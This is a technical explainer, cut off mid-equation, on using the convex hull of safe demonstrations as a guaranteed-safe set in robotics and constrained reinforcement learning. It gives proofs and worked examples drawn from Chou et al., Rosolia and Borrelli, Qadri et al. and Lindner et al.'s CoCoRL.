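# Convex hulls of safe demonstrations as guaranteed-safe sets

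## Constraints, demonstrations and two ways of mixing them

In machine learning and robotics, the convex hull of safe demonstrations is a set of behaviours that a system can treat as safe without being given the safety rule. Someone shows the system several safe ways of acting, and the hull is the set of all weighted averages of these demonstrations. If the unknown rule is convex, a geometric property defined below, everything in the hull obeys it. The method needs no unsafe examples, and the system never has to work out the rule.

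Driving is the usual example. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a crossing where some drivers turn left and others turn right. The drivers have different destinations and prefer different driving styles, but they all keep their distance from other cars and stay in the correct lane. A learner sees only how they drive, and isn't told their destinations or the rules. If it must then go straight, which none of the recorded drivers did, their routes are of little use, but the limits they all respected still apply.

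Limits can be written down by hand or folded into a single score for good driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that they could write such a score themselves, although both could drive competently. A score is also poorly suited to safety rules. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, point out that a self-driving car absolutely has to avoid collisions, but it can trade a penalty for colliding against comfort or speed. A penalty also makes demonstrations harder to interpret, because when a driver swerves, an observer cannot tell whether the driver was avoiding the penalty or simply preferred the other route.

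### Safe sets and hulls

A state is a description of the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken along the way, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A constraint is a requirement that a state, trajectory or policy either meets or fails. The true safe set contains everything that meets the actual constraints, which the learner does not know.

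A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, or a policy, that the learner knows or assumes to satisfy those constraints. Authors differ on how well a demonstration must also perform its task. Chou and colleagues require its cost to be within a fixed factor of the best achievable cost, because their method infers constraints from the lower-cost trajectories that the demonstrator did not take. The safety guarantee of Lindner and colleagues requires only that the demonstration be safe, even if it performs the task poorly.

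A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, and so is the range of speeds below a speed limit. The free floor of a room with a pillar in the middle is not convex: two people can stand on opposite sides of the pillar, both on free floor, while the line between them runs through the stone. The convex hull of points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ is the set of all their weighted averages,

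$$\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k = 1.$$

In the plane, the convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. It is also the smallest convex set that contains the points, so if the true safe set is convex and contains the demonstrations, it must also contain their hull. The next section gives the proof for states.

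A learner needs some assumption of this kind to conclude anything about places no demonstrator has visited. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019 manuscript of the journal version) compares two ways of describing an unknown constraint. The first divides the space into cells, each of which can be safe or unsafe independently, so learning that one cell is safe never shows that another is. The second fixes the general shape of the constraint and leaves only some parameters open, so a point that no demonstration touched can be safe under every parameter value that fits the data. These points and the demonstrated ones form the guaranteed-safe set, which contains everything that is safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations and the stated assumptions. If convexity is the only assumption, the guaranteed-safe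 set is exactly the convex hull of the demonstrations, since the hull is itself convex and could be the whole true safe set.

Carathéodory's theorem (1911) shows that every point in the convex hull of a set of demonstrations in $d$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. For example, if four demonstrations lie at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), the point (1, 2) is a weighted average of just three, with weight ¼ on (0, 0), ¼ on (4, 0) and ½ on (0, 4). With 200 demonstrations in five dimensions, each point of the hull is a weighted average of at most six, though different points may need different demonstrations.

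### Decision problems with limits

For behaviour that unfolds over time and involves chance, the standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step also earns a reward. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less, so that step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a limit $\xi_j$ for each. A policy $\pi$ is safe if its expected discounted total of every cost stays within the limit:

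$$J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_j(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \xi_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected cost is the sum of the costs of all state-action pairs, each weighted by its occupancy measure: $J_j(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, c_j(s,a)$.

A table of occupancies becomes unwieldy when there are many states. Lindner and colleagues instead describe each step by $d$ features, such as speed or heading, and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights $\phi_j$. The feature expectations $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features, and the expected cost is $J_j(\pi) = \phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi)$. Each policy then corresponds to a point in $d$-dimensional space, and each unknown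 limit to a flat boundary in that space. With finitely many states and actions, the assumption loses no generality, because the occupancy measure can itself serve as the vector of feature expectations.

In a simple example, a car on a road with a single state goes either fast or slow at each step. The discount factor is ½, so the steps have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2. Going fast has a cost of 1 and going slow has a cost of 0. The expected discounted cost must be at most 1, but the learner does not know this limit. There are two features: speeding, which is 1 for fast and 0 for slow, and distance covered, which is 1 for fast and ½ for slow.

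| Policy | Chance of going fast at each step | Occupancy (fast, slow) | Feature expectations (speeding, distance) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver | 0.1 | (0.2, 1.8) | (0.2, 1.1) | yes |
| Brisk driver | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | yes, exactly at it |
| One fair coin flip, then one of the two throughout | 0.1 or 0.5 | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 1.3) | yes |
| Always fast | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | no |

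If the cautious and the brisk driver are the two demonstrations, the hull is the segment from (0.2, 1.1) to (1, 1.5), and the coin-flip policy is at its midpoint. A driver who never goes fast would be safe, but their feature expectations, (0, 1), lie outside the hull because neither demonstration was that slow.

In a CMDP, a policy is safe if its expected costs stay within their limits, even if individual runs exceed them. A still smaller example, which Lindner and colleagues use for a different purpose, shows this. There are two actions, and only the first step counts. Each action incurs a cost of 1 under its own constraint, and each constraint has a limit of ½. The only policy within both limits picks each action with probability ½. Every run of that policy exceeds one of the two limits, but the policy is safe because each expected cost is exactly ½.

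### Averaging and drawing lots

"Mixing" two demonstrations can mean two quite different operations.

Averaging combines the demonstrated states. If one driver passes a point 2 metres from the kerb and another passes it at 4 metres, averaging them equally gives a position 3 metres away, where neither drove. Averaging entire trajectories in the same way, moment by moment, gives a new path, which the car may or may not be able to follow. If the equations of motion are linear, averaging the control inputs along with the states produces a path that obeys them.

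A mixture policy works on whole behaviours. Abbeel and Ng describe it as a coin with bias $\lambda$: with probability $\lambda$ the system follows policy $\pi_1$ from beginning to end, and otherwise it follows $\pi_2$ from beginning to end. The feature expectations of the mixture are then the weighted average of the two originals,

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \lambda\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_2).$$

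The mixture averages totals and leaves the states alone. It visits no state that neither $\pi_1$ nor $\pi_2$ would have visited.

For example, a truck is parked in the middle of the road, and one demonstrator passes it on the left and another on the right. Averaging their positions puts the car into the truck. Choosing one of the two demonstrations at random for each run sends the car past on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the other half, so it never touches the truck.

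The lottery has to take place once, at the start. Suppose that the car first picks a side and then, alongside the truck, either keeps to that side or cuts across and hits it, and that a collision costs 1. Both demonstrators have expected cost zero. A car that flips a fair coin at each step cuts across half the time, so its expected cost is ½ (ignoring the discount), even though it only blends the action probabilities of two harmless drivers. This can happen because a policy's expected return is in general neither convex nor concave in its action probabilities, as *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) notes. A single policy without an initial lottery can still reproduce the mixture's state-action frequencies, according to *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022), but its action probabilities have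 to reflect which of the original policies reaches each state. In the truck example, that policy flips a coin at the first step and then always keeps to the chosen side.

Averaging is safe if the safe states form a convex set, but the parked truck makes that set non-convex. If the constraints are limits on expected totals, as in a CMDP, drawing lots is safe whatever the shape of the free road. The proof for feature expectations, two sections later, assumes constraints of this second kind.

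The hull of feature expectations also includes policies that are not mixtures of the demonstrated ones. These policies are safe too, because policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected costs. Suppose some demonstrators turn left and others turn right, and the features record speed, distance to other cars and lane-keeping but not which way the car turns. A policy that drives straight can then have feature expectations inside the hull, even though no mixture of the demonstrators' policies ever drives straight. If the features also record the turn, the same policy falls outside the hull.

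### Where the idea came from

Choosing at random between policies predates this work on demonstrations; *Double Duality* (2024) credits the construction to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. Abbeel and Ng brought it to learning from demonstration in 2004, to imitate an expert in a problem without safety limits. Their algorithm produces a series of policies, finds the point in the hull of their feature expectations closest to the expert's, and reaches that point by choosing among the policies at random. By Carathéodory's theorem, this needs at most one more policy than there are features. In 2018, Chou, Berenson and Ozay posed the problem of inferring an unknown constraint shared across tasks. They assumed that the learner knows the system's dynamics and each demonstrator's objective, and reasoned that any trajectory the demonstrator could have taken that would have done better on that objective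 must violate the constraint. They mostly mapped the unsafe region, but the journal version adds that when the safe set is known to be convex, one can take the hull of points known to be safe. Lindner and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, dropped the requirement that the learner know the demonstrators' objectives or the dynamics, and used the hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations as the safe set.

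Later papers have extended constraint inference. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the idea of a safe region with flat faces from CMDPs and applies it to the internal features of language models. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks start and goal points close to a suspected obstacle, so that the next demonstration is likely to run right against it. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) fits constraints, including nonconvex ones, to visual demonstrations. When constraints are nonconvex, a plain convex hull is not guaranteed to be safe.

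## Proof for constraints that are convex in the state

In the simplest case, the unknown constraint requires the state to lie in the true safe set $S$ at every moment. The learner knows only that $S$ is convex and contains the demonstrated states $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Each safe trajectory supplies one such state per recorded moment, so even a few trajectories can give many states.

### The hull theorem

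If $S$ is convex and contains $x_1, \dots, x_k$, it contains their whole convex hull. The definition of convexity covers only two points at a time, so the proof adds the demonstrated states one by one. Suppose that $S$ contains every weighted average of the first $k-1$ states, and let $x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k$ be a weighted average of all $k$. If $\lambda_k = 1$, then $x$ is simply $x_k$, which is safe. Otherwise,

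$$x = (1-\lambda_k)\,y + \lambda_k x_k, \qquad y = \sum_{i<k} \frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_k}\, x_i.$$

The weights in $y$ are non-negative and sum to one, so $y$ is a weighted average of the first $k-1$ states and lies in $S$. The point $x$ is on the segment between $y$ and $x_k$, both of which are safe, so $x$ is safe too.

The learner doesn't need to know how many rules there are, because if each rule has a convex safe set, the states that obey all the rules also form a convex set. A segment between two such states stays inside every rule's safe set. For a linear limit $a^{\top}x \le b$, the theorem reduces to the fact that an average of numbers no greater than $b$ is no greater than $b$.

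No state outside the hull is guaranteed to be safe. By the theorem, every convex set that contains the demonstrations also contains their hull. The hull is itself such a set, so the intersection of all these sets is the hull. Any of them could be the true safe set, so their intersection is the guaranteed-safe set. A method that certifies any state outside the hull is therefore wrong whenever the true safe set is the hull.

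Knowing that the rule is a single linear limit would not extend the guarantee beyond the hull either, if the limit's direction and level are both unknown. For any point $q$ outside the hull of finitely many demonstrations $x_i$, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a direction $w$ and a level $b$ such that $w^{\top}x_i \le b$ for every $i$ and $w^{\top}q > b$. The demonstrations are therefore consistent with the rule $w^{\top}x \le b$, which would make $q$ unsafe.

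### Checking whether a state is in the hull

To certify a state $x$, the learner looks for weights that produce it:

$$\text{find } \lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k \ge 0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i x_i = x.$$

This is a linear program with $k$ unknowns and, in $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ equations. It has no objective because any solution is enough. The learner doesn't need to compute the facets of the hull, which can be extremely numerous in high dimensions. If the program has a solution, the weights certify that the state is in the hull, and anyone can check them by multiplication and addition. If it has no solution, linear programming duality gives the separating direction $w$ and level $b$, which prove that the state is outside the hull.

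For example, suppose that two machines share an electrical circuit and draw $x$ and $y$ kilowatts. The circuit can carry 10 kilowatts in total, so the hidden limit is $x + y \le 10$, with $x, y \ge 0$. The learner has seen the machines run safely at (1, 2), (8, 1) and (2, 7). To find out whether (4, 3) is safe, it solves

$$\lambda_1 + 8\lambda_2 + 2\lambda_3 = 4, \qquad 2\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + 7\lambda_3 = 3, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1.$$

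The weights are ⅓, 7⁄18 and 5⁄18. All three are non-negative, so (4, 3) is certified safe, even though the learner has not inferred that the constraint limits the total or that the limit is 10.

For (5, 5) the only solution is −⅙, 17⁄36 and 25⁄36, and because the first weight is negative, (5, 5) is outside the hull. It is safe, since its total is exactly 10 kilowatts, but the demonstrations can't certify it. Their totals were 3, 9 and 9, so a circuit that could carry only 9 kilowatts would also have allowed them. The hull is a triangle with an area of 18, and the true safe set has an area of 50, so the three demonstrations certify 36% of the safe set. The state (0, 0), with both machines off, is also uncertified, because a convex rule could require a minimum load.

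### What the assumption of convexity adds

Without any assumption about the shape of the safe set, a demonstration guarantees the safety of only the states it visits. In the grid method of Chou and colleagues, for example, each cell has the value 0 if it is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated trajectory must have the value 0, and every lower-cost trajectory that the demonstrator could have taken must contain at least one cell with the value 1. Any assignment that meets both requirements is a candidate for the unsafe set.

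If we take any candidate and change the value of a cell that no demonstration visited to 1 (unsafe), the result is another valid candidate. The first requirement still holds because it concerns only visited cells. The second requires at least one unsafe cell on certain trajectories, and adding an unsafe cell cannot break it. So no unvisited cell is guaranteed safe, however many demonstrations there are.

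Chou and colleagues counted the candidates in a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. At the start there are $2^{25}$ candidates, or about 33.5 million.

| Demonstrations | Candidates left, using safe demonstrations only | Candidates left, using cheaper trajectories as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations pass through 17 of the 25 cells, and each of the other eight could be safe or unsafe, which gives $2^8 = 256$ candidates. Adding the shorter trajectories reduces the candidates to three by showing that six of the eight cells are unsafe and that at least one of the remaining two is. Chou and colleagues explain that no further task could distinguish those two, because no shorter path passes through only one of them. The only cells guaranteed safe are still the 17 that the demonstrations visited.

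In the parametric method of Chou and colleagues, only a parameter $\theta$ is unknown, and the learner can add the hull of the demonstrated states to the known safe set if the possible safe sets are convex. Each safe set that fits the data contains the demonstrated states and, by the hull theorem, their hull, so every point of the hull is safe whichever value of $\theta$ is correct. Likewise, if the possible unsafe sets are convex, they treat the hull of known unsafe states as unsafe. Using the hull also saves computation. For a general parameterisation, they test one state at a time by requiring it to be unsafe and using a solver to check whether any value of $\theta$ still fits the data. If none does, the state is safe. For states inside the hull, the much simpler linear program above is enough.

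A more specific assumption certifies more, but it has to be true. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, proved that the guaranteed-safe set lies inside the true safe set if the learner knows the form of the constraint exactly. The true parameter value always fits the data, so a state that is safe under every fitting value is safe under the true one. They also proved that the guarantee survives if the assumed form is more flexible than necessary, for example if the learner allows for five rectangular obstacles and there are three. It can fail if the form is too simple. The two machines illustrate both cases:

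| What the learner assumes about the limit | Certified states | (4, 3), safe | (5, 5), safe | (8, 7), unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the three demonstrated states | no | no | no |
| The safe set is convex | the triangle between them | yes | no | no |
| There is a cap on the total load | total of at most 9 | yes | no | no |
| Each machine has its own cap (false) | $x \le 8$ and $y \le 7$ | yes | yes | **yes** |

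Assuming a cap on the total, which is correct here, raises the certified share from 36% to 81%, but wrongly assuming separate caps certifies a load of 15 kilowatts on a circuit that can carry 10. Convexity is a weaker assumption and therefore safer, but it can also be false. It fails in the 5 × 5 grid, where a straight line from inside the U to the outside runs through one of its arms. A later section deals with obstacles of this kind.

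### Safe now, but not for long

A state can satisfy the constraint and still lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not hit the wall, but it cannot brake in time.

Suppose a vehicle moves on a straight track, and its state is its position and speed. Each step adds the speed to the position and the control input to the speed. Position and speed must both stay between −4 and 4, and the input between −1 and 1. At position 2 and speed 2, the vehicle is well within these limits. After one step, its position is 4 whatever the input, and its speed is at least 1 even under full braking. After the second step, its position is at least 5, which breaks the limit.

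If a demonstration stops too early, say after taking the vehicle from (0, 2) to (2, 2), every recorded state may obey the limits. The hull theorem then applies and correctly certifies that (2, 2) satisfies the constraint, but it doesn't show that the vehicle can stay within the limits afterwards.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, give conditions under which this problem does not arise. The system must be linear, with next state $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the input and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The sets of allowed states and allowed inputs must both be convex. Every stored trajectory must end at a safe rest point $x_F$, where zero input is allowed and keeps the system in place, so $x_F = Ax_F$.

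Call the stored states $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the inputs recorded at them $u_1, \dots, u_m$, and the states that followed $z_1^+, \dots, z_m^+$. Every $z_i^+$ is itself a stored state, because each trajectory either continues or has reached the rest point. Now suppose that the system is at some state $x = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i$ in the hull. Apply the same weighted average of the recorded inputs, $\bar u = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$, which is an allowed input because the allowed inputs form a convex set. Then

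$$Ax + B\bar u = \sum_i \lambda_i (A z_i + B u_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i^+.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of stored states, so the next state is also in the hull. Repeating this step keeps the system in the hull forever, a property called control invariance. By the hull theorem, every state along the way is safe.

Two recorded runs of the vehicle illustrate the proof. Each state is a pair (position, speed), and both runs end at rest at position 0. A third run starts halfway between them, at a state in neither recorded run.

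| Step | Run A | Input | Run B | Input | Average | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3, 1) | 0 | (−3, 2) | −1 | (−3, 1.5) | −½ |
| 1 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1.5, 1) | −½ |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −½ |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The averaged inputs bring the new run to rest at the same point. A run built this way arrives no later than the slowest of the runs it averages. Rosolia and Borrelli also allow trajectories that approach the rest point without reaching it.

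To use this argument, the learner only has to know that the system is linear and that the limits are convex. It does not need to know the limits themselves, and it does not need the matrices $A$ and $B$ if the demonstrations include the inputs. If the demonstrations record only states, the learner needs the matrices to work out which inputs the demonstrator used. With nonlinear dynamics the middle step of the equation fails, because the average of two motions is no longer a motion the system can perform.

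Rosolia and Borrelli use the hull differently, in a controller that is given the limits and repeats the same task many times. At each step it plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input and plans again, and each plan must end in the hull of the states from earlier successful runs. Because the hull is invariant, the controller can always extend the old plan by one more step, so it always has a valid plan. An earlier version, from 2016, required the plan to end at a state the system had already visited. For linear systems, using the hull instead makes the planning problem convex, and they report that it can then be solved several orders of magnitude faster. A learner that isn't given the limits would have to keep the whole plan inside the hull, not only its last state.

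When wind, friction and other disturbances act on the system, a recording shows only what happened under the disturbances of that run. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) therefore takes the hull of all the states that the controlled system could have reached under the allowed disturbances. This hull is also invariant, because a disturbance $w$ that adds to the next state adds the same $w$ to every term of the average, and each term stays in the stored set by assumption. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) uses linearity in the same way to build a hull that grows from one run to the next. In practice, recorded runs only approximate the set of reachable states, so a hull built from recordings alone is not strictly guaranteed to be invariant.

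### What safe demonstrations reveal about a moving system

Demonstrators also avoid states from which a violation is unavoidable, because otherwise their demonstrations would end in one. The demonstrations therefore carry information about more than the constraint. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) worked out what this means for inverse constraint learning, in which the learner knows the demonstrator's reward and looks for the constraint that explains why the demonstrator passed up more rewarding behaviour. They distinguish the failure set, the states where the violation has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, all the states from which a violation is inevitable under worst-case disturbances. The tube includes the failure set. For the vehicle above, the state (2, 2) is in the tube but not in the failure set.

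The first result is that a demonstrator who avoids only the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. A policy that enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a policy that avoids the failure set also avoids the tube. Conversely, a policy that avoids the tube avoids the failure set because the tube contains it. So we cannot tell from safe demonstrations alone which of the two sets the demonstrator had in mind.

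Their second result concerns an ideal learner, which first computes an unconstrained policy that maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus makes the policy visit every state with some probability. The learner then trains a classifier to tell the states this policy visits from those the demonstrator visits. The best classifier scores each state by the logarithm of the policy's visiting frequency divided by the demonstrator's, which is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator also acts with some randomness and visits every state outside the tube, the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

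This proof requires a perfect solver and a demonstrator that goes everywhere it safely can. Qadri and colleagues accept that the second condition is hard to guarantee in practice. Combining demonstrations from many tasks covers more of the space, and the result holds as long as the tasks share dynamics and a constraint.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with a circular obstacle of radius 1, using about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. One version of the car had control inputs up to 1.5, so it could change its speed and heading quickly, while the other was limited to 0.7. They also computed both tubes numerically from the known obstacle. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the learned constraints resembled the computed tubes for both cars. The numerical scores are weaker support than the pictures because, according to their caption, they measure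 agreement with the failure set rather than with the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered poorly. They suggest that earlier work overlooked the difference between the tube and the obstacle because it often used agile systems, which can turn or stop almost at once and so have tubes barely larger than the obstacle.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use this result to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. They can take the labels from a learned tube because the states outside the tube form the largest set in which the system can be kept forever. They then train a neural network on these labels to correct a controller's inputs whenever those inputs would take the system out of the safe region. In four simulated systems,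 including a car and a quadrotor, their method did better than two existing methods and about as well as a network trained on the true labels. It can be too cautious, because it may label a state unsafe when the demonstrator avoided it for reasons unrelated to safety. The hull would leave such a state uncertified, or certify it if it lies between demonstrated states.

For linear systems with convex limits, the states from which the system can stay safe forever form a convex set, by the same averaging of inputs as before. Demonstrations that end at a safe rest point lie in this set, and so does their hull. If some allowed states lead unavoidably to a violation, the hull can therefore never cover the whole true safe set. In the vehicle example, no number of complete demonstrations will certify (2, 2).

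The hull also depends on which vehicle gave the demonstrations. A vehicle with stronger brakes, with inputs down to −2, can pass through (2, 2) safely and stop at position 4. If this vehicle provides the demonstrations, the hull contains (2, 2), which also satisfies the position and speed limits. But if the vehicle with weaker brakes enters that state because the hull certifies it as safe, it will exceed the position limit two steps later. Qadri and colleagues find a milder problem when they transfer a learned tube from one system to another. The tube always contains the failure set, and they require the new system to avoid the tube for the entire run, so a mismatch makes the new system too cautious or leaves it with no possible policy. A system that uses a hull from another system's demonstrations gets the same protection only if it checks that it can stay in the hull, as well as whether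 it is there now.

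## Proof for constraints on feature expectations

The convex hull of safe states can include a parked truck that the demonstrations drove around, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe. If the constraints limit expected totals, the learner can use the convex hull of feature expectations instead. Lindner and colleagues call this method Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). Given its assumptions, the central proof takes one line.

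### From linear costs to a safe hull

As before, each cost is a weighted sum of known features, $c_j(s,a) = \phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, and the learner does not know the weights, the limits $\xi_j$ or how many limits there are. The weights are the same at every step, so we can take them outside the expectation:

$$J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \phi_j^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi).$$

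Lemma 1 of Lindner and colleagues is that the true safe set is then convex in feature expectations. Take two safe policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and any policy $\pi$ with $\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \lambda\mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{f}(\pi_2)$. For every limit,

$$J_j(\pi) = \lambda J_j(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)J_j(\pi_2) \le \lambda\xi_j + (1-\lambda)\xi_j = \xi_j.$$

Theorem 1 applies the same step to all the demonstrations at once. If $\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$, with non-negative weights that sum to one, then $J_j(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i J_j(\pi_i) \le \xi_j$. Every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is therefore safe.

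Suppose a delivery drone flies over houses and a motorway. The features are the minutes it spends over each, and we ignore discounting for simplicity. The hidden limit is 5 expected minutes over the two together. Three pilots demonstrate policies with expected minutes of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1), where the first number is for houses. A new policy takes a route that none of the pilots flew and has expected minutes of (2, 2). This is the equally weighted average of the three demonstrations, so its expected total is (5 + 5 + 2)/3 = 4. The learner can infer that the new policy is within the limit without knowing that the limit applies to the total, because the policy's cost is an average of three costs that were all within the limit.

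### Limits that are convex but not linear

The costs do not have to be linear in the feature expectations. It is enough that each constraint has the form $g(\mathbf{f}(\pi)) \le 0$ for some convex function $g$, because then

$$g\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{f}(\pi_i)\Big) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, g(\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)) \le 0.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) uses constraints of this general kind. Its algorithm takes a convex set and looks for a policy whose expected measurements fall inside it, whereas CoCoRL starts from the policies and looks for the set. In one test problem, an agent crosses a grid with limits on its path length and its probability of hitting a rock, and it must also spread its visits almost evenly over the grid. The last requirement is convex, although it doesn't cap any single cost. With two cells, for instance,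 policies that split their visits 70–30 and 30–70 are equally far from an even split, and their average is exactly even.

The opposite requirement, to stay at least some distance from an even split, is not convex, because the same two policies could both satisfy it while their average violates it.

The constraint must also depend on the policy only through expected values. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) notes that a mixture policy averages any "first-moment statistic", such as the expected cost or the distribution of states. Variance does not average this way. If one pilot always spends 1 minute over houses and another always spends 4, each has zero variance, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip gives a variance of 2.25. A later section covers limits on risk.

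### What the learner does not need to know

The proof uses only the fact that each demonstrator's expected costs were within the limits, so it needs neither known rewards nor optimal demonstrations. A pilot who gets lost but respects the limits gives as good a point for the hull as an expert does. The lost pilot's point may even be more useful, since experts on similar tasks tend to fly in similar ways.

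The learner does not need the dynamics to build the hull either. It can estimate each demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over recorded runs, and a later section covers the estimation error. But it needs a way to predict the feature expectations of a new policy, such as a model or a simulator, because measuring them on the real system would mean running the policy before knowing whether it is safe.

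Other methods have more requirements. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) divides most of them into two families. Constrained inverse optimal control searches for constraints under which each demonstration satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, and typically assumes that the dynamics and the form of the constraint are known. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can handle unknown dynamics and flexible constraints, but it usually has to explore and may violate the constraint while doing so. One offline method avoids exploration by using a second set of recordings, from policies that may have been unsafe.

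Zhang and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both. They fit a dynamics model to safe demonstrations, use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat that behaviour as evidence of where the constraint lies. This requires no unsafe data or known dynamics, but it still assumes locally optimal demonstrators and, in the main version, a known reward. Under these assumptions, the learner gets an estimate of the constraint on both sides of its boundary, whereas a hull contains no information about which behaviour is unsafe.

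CoCoRL makes a demanding assumption of its own, that the features capture everything the costs depend on. If pilots also avoid flying at night and no feature records the time of day, a night flight can have feature expectations inside the hull. The section on nonlinear features returns to this problem.

### Turning the hull into costs and limits

A learner with a hull must still find a good policy inside it. Theorem 2 of Lindner and colleagues reduces this to solving an inferred CMDP. The hull of finitely many points is a polytope, so it is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities $a_j^{\top}\mathbf{f} \le b_j$, one for each facet. The learner turns each inequality into a cost $\hat c_j(s,a) = a_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s,a)$ with limit $b_j$. The safe policies of the resulting CMDP are exactly those in the hull, and any CMDP algorithm can solve the CMDP for any new reward.

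The three pilots' hull is a triangle, so the inferred CMDP has three costs:

| Facet | Cost of a minute over houses | Cost of a minute over the motorway | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 + f_2 \le 5$ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $f_1 \ge 1$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $f_2 \ge 1$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only the first row matches the real limit. The other two appear because every pilot happened to spend at least a minute over houses and a minute over the motorway, and the negative costs force the new policy to do the same. So the inferred costs are not an estimate of the true ones, even though they lead to safe policies.

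If the best policy in the true safe set lies in the hull, solving the inferred CMDP finds that policy or an equally good one. Suppose a minute over either area shortens the trip enough to save 2 cents. A safe policy can then save at most 10 cents, and the policy at (4, 1), which is in the hull, saves that much. If a minute over houses instead saves 3 cents and a minute over the motorway still saves 2, the best safe policy is at (5, 0) and saves 15 cents, but the best policy in the hull is still at (4, 1) and saves 14. The regret, meaning the reward lost by staying in the hull, is 1 cent.

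The list of facets can be far longer than the list of demonstrations. By the upper bound theorem for polytopes, the hull of 100 points in ten dimensions can have about 61 million facets. If the system has finitely many states and the learner knows the dynamics, it can avoid them by searching for the policy and the weights at the same time:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0,\ \lambda \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathbf{f}(s,a) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i), \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

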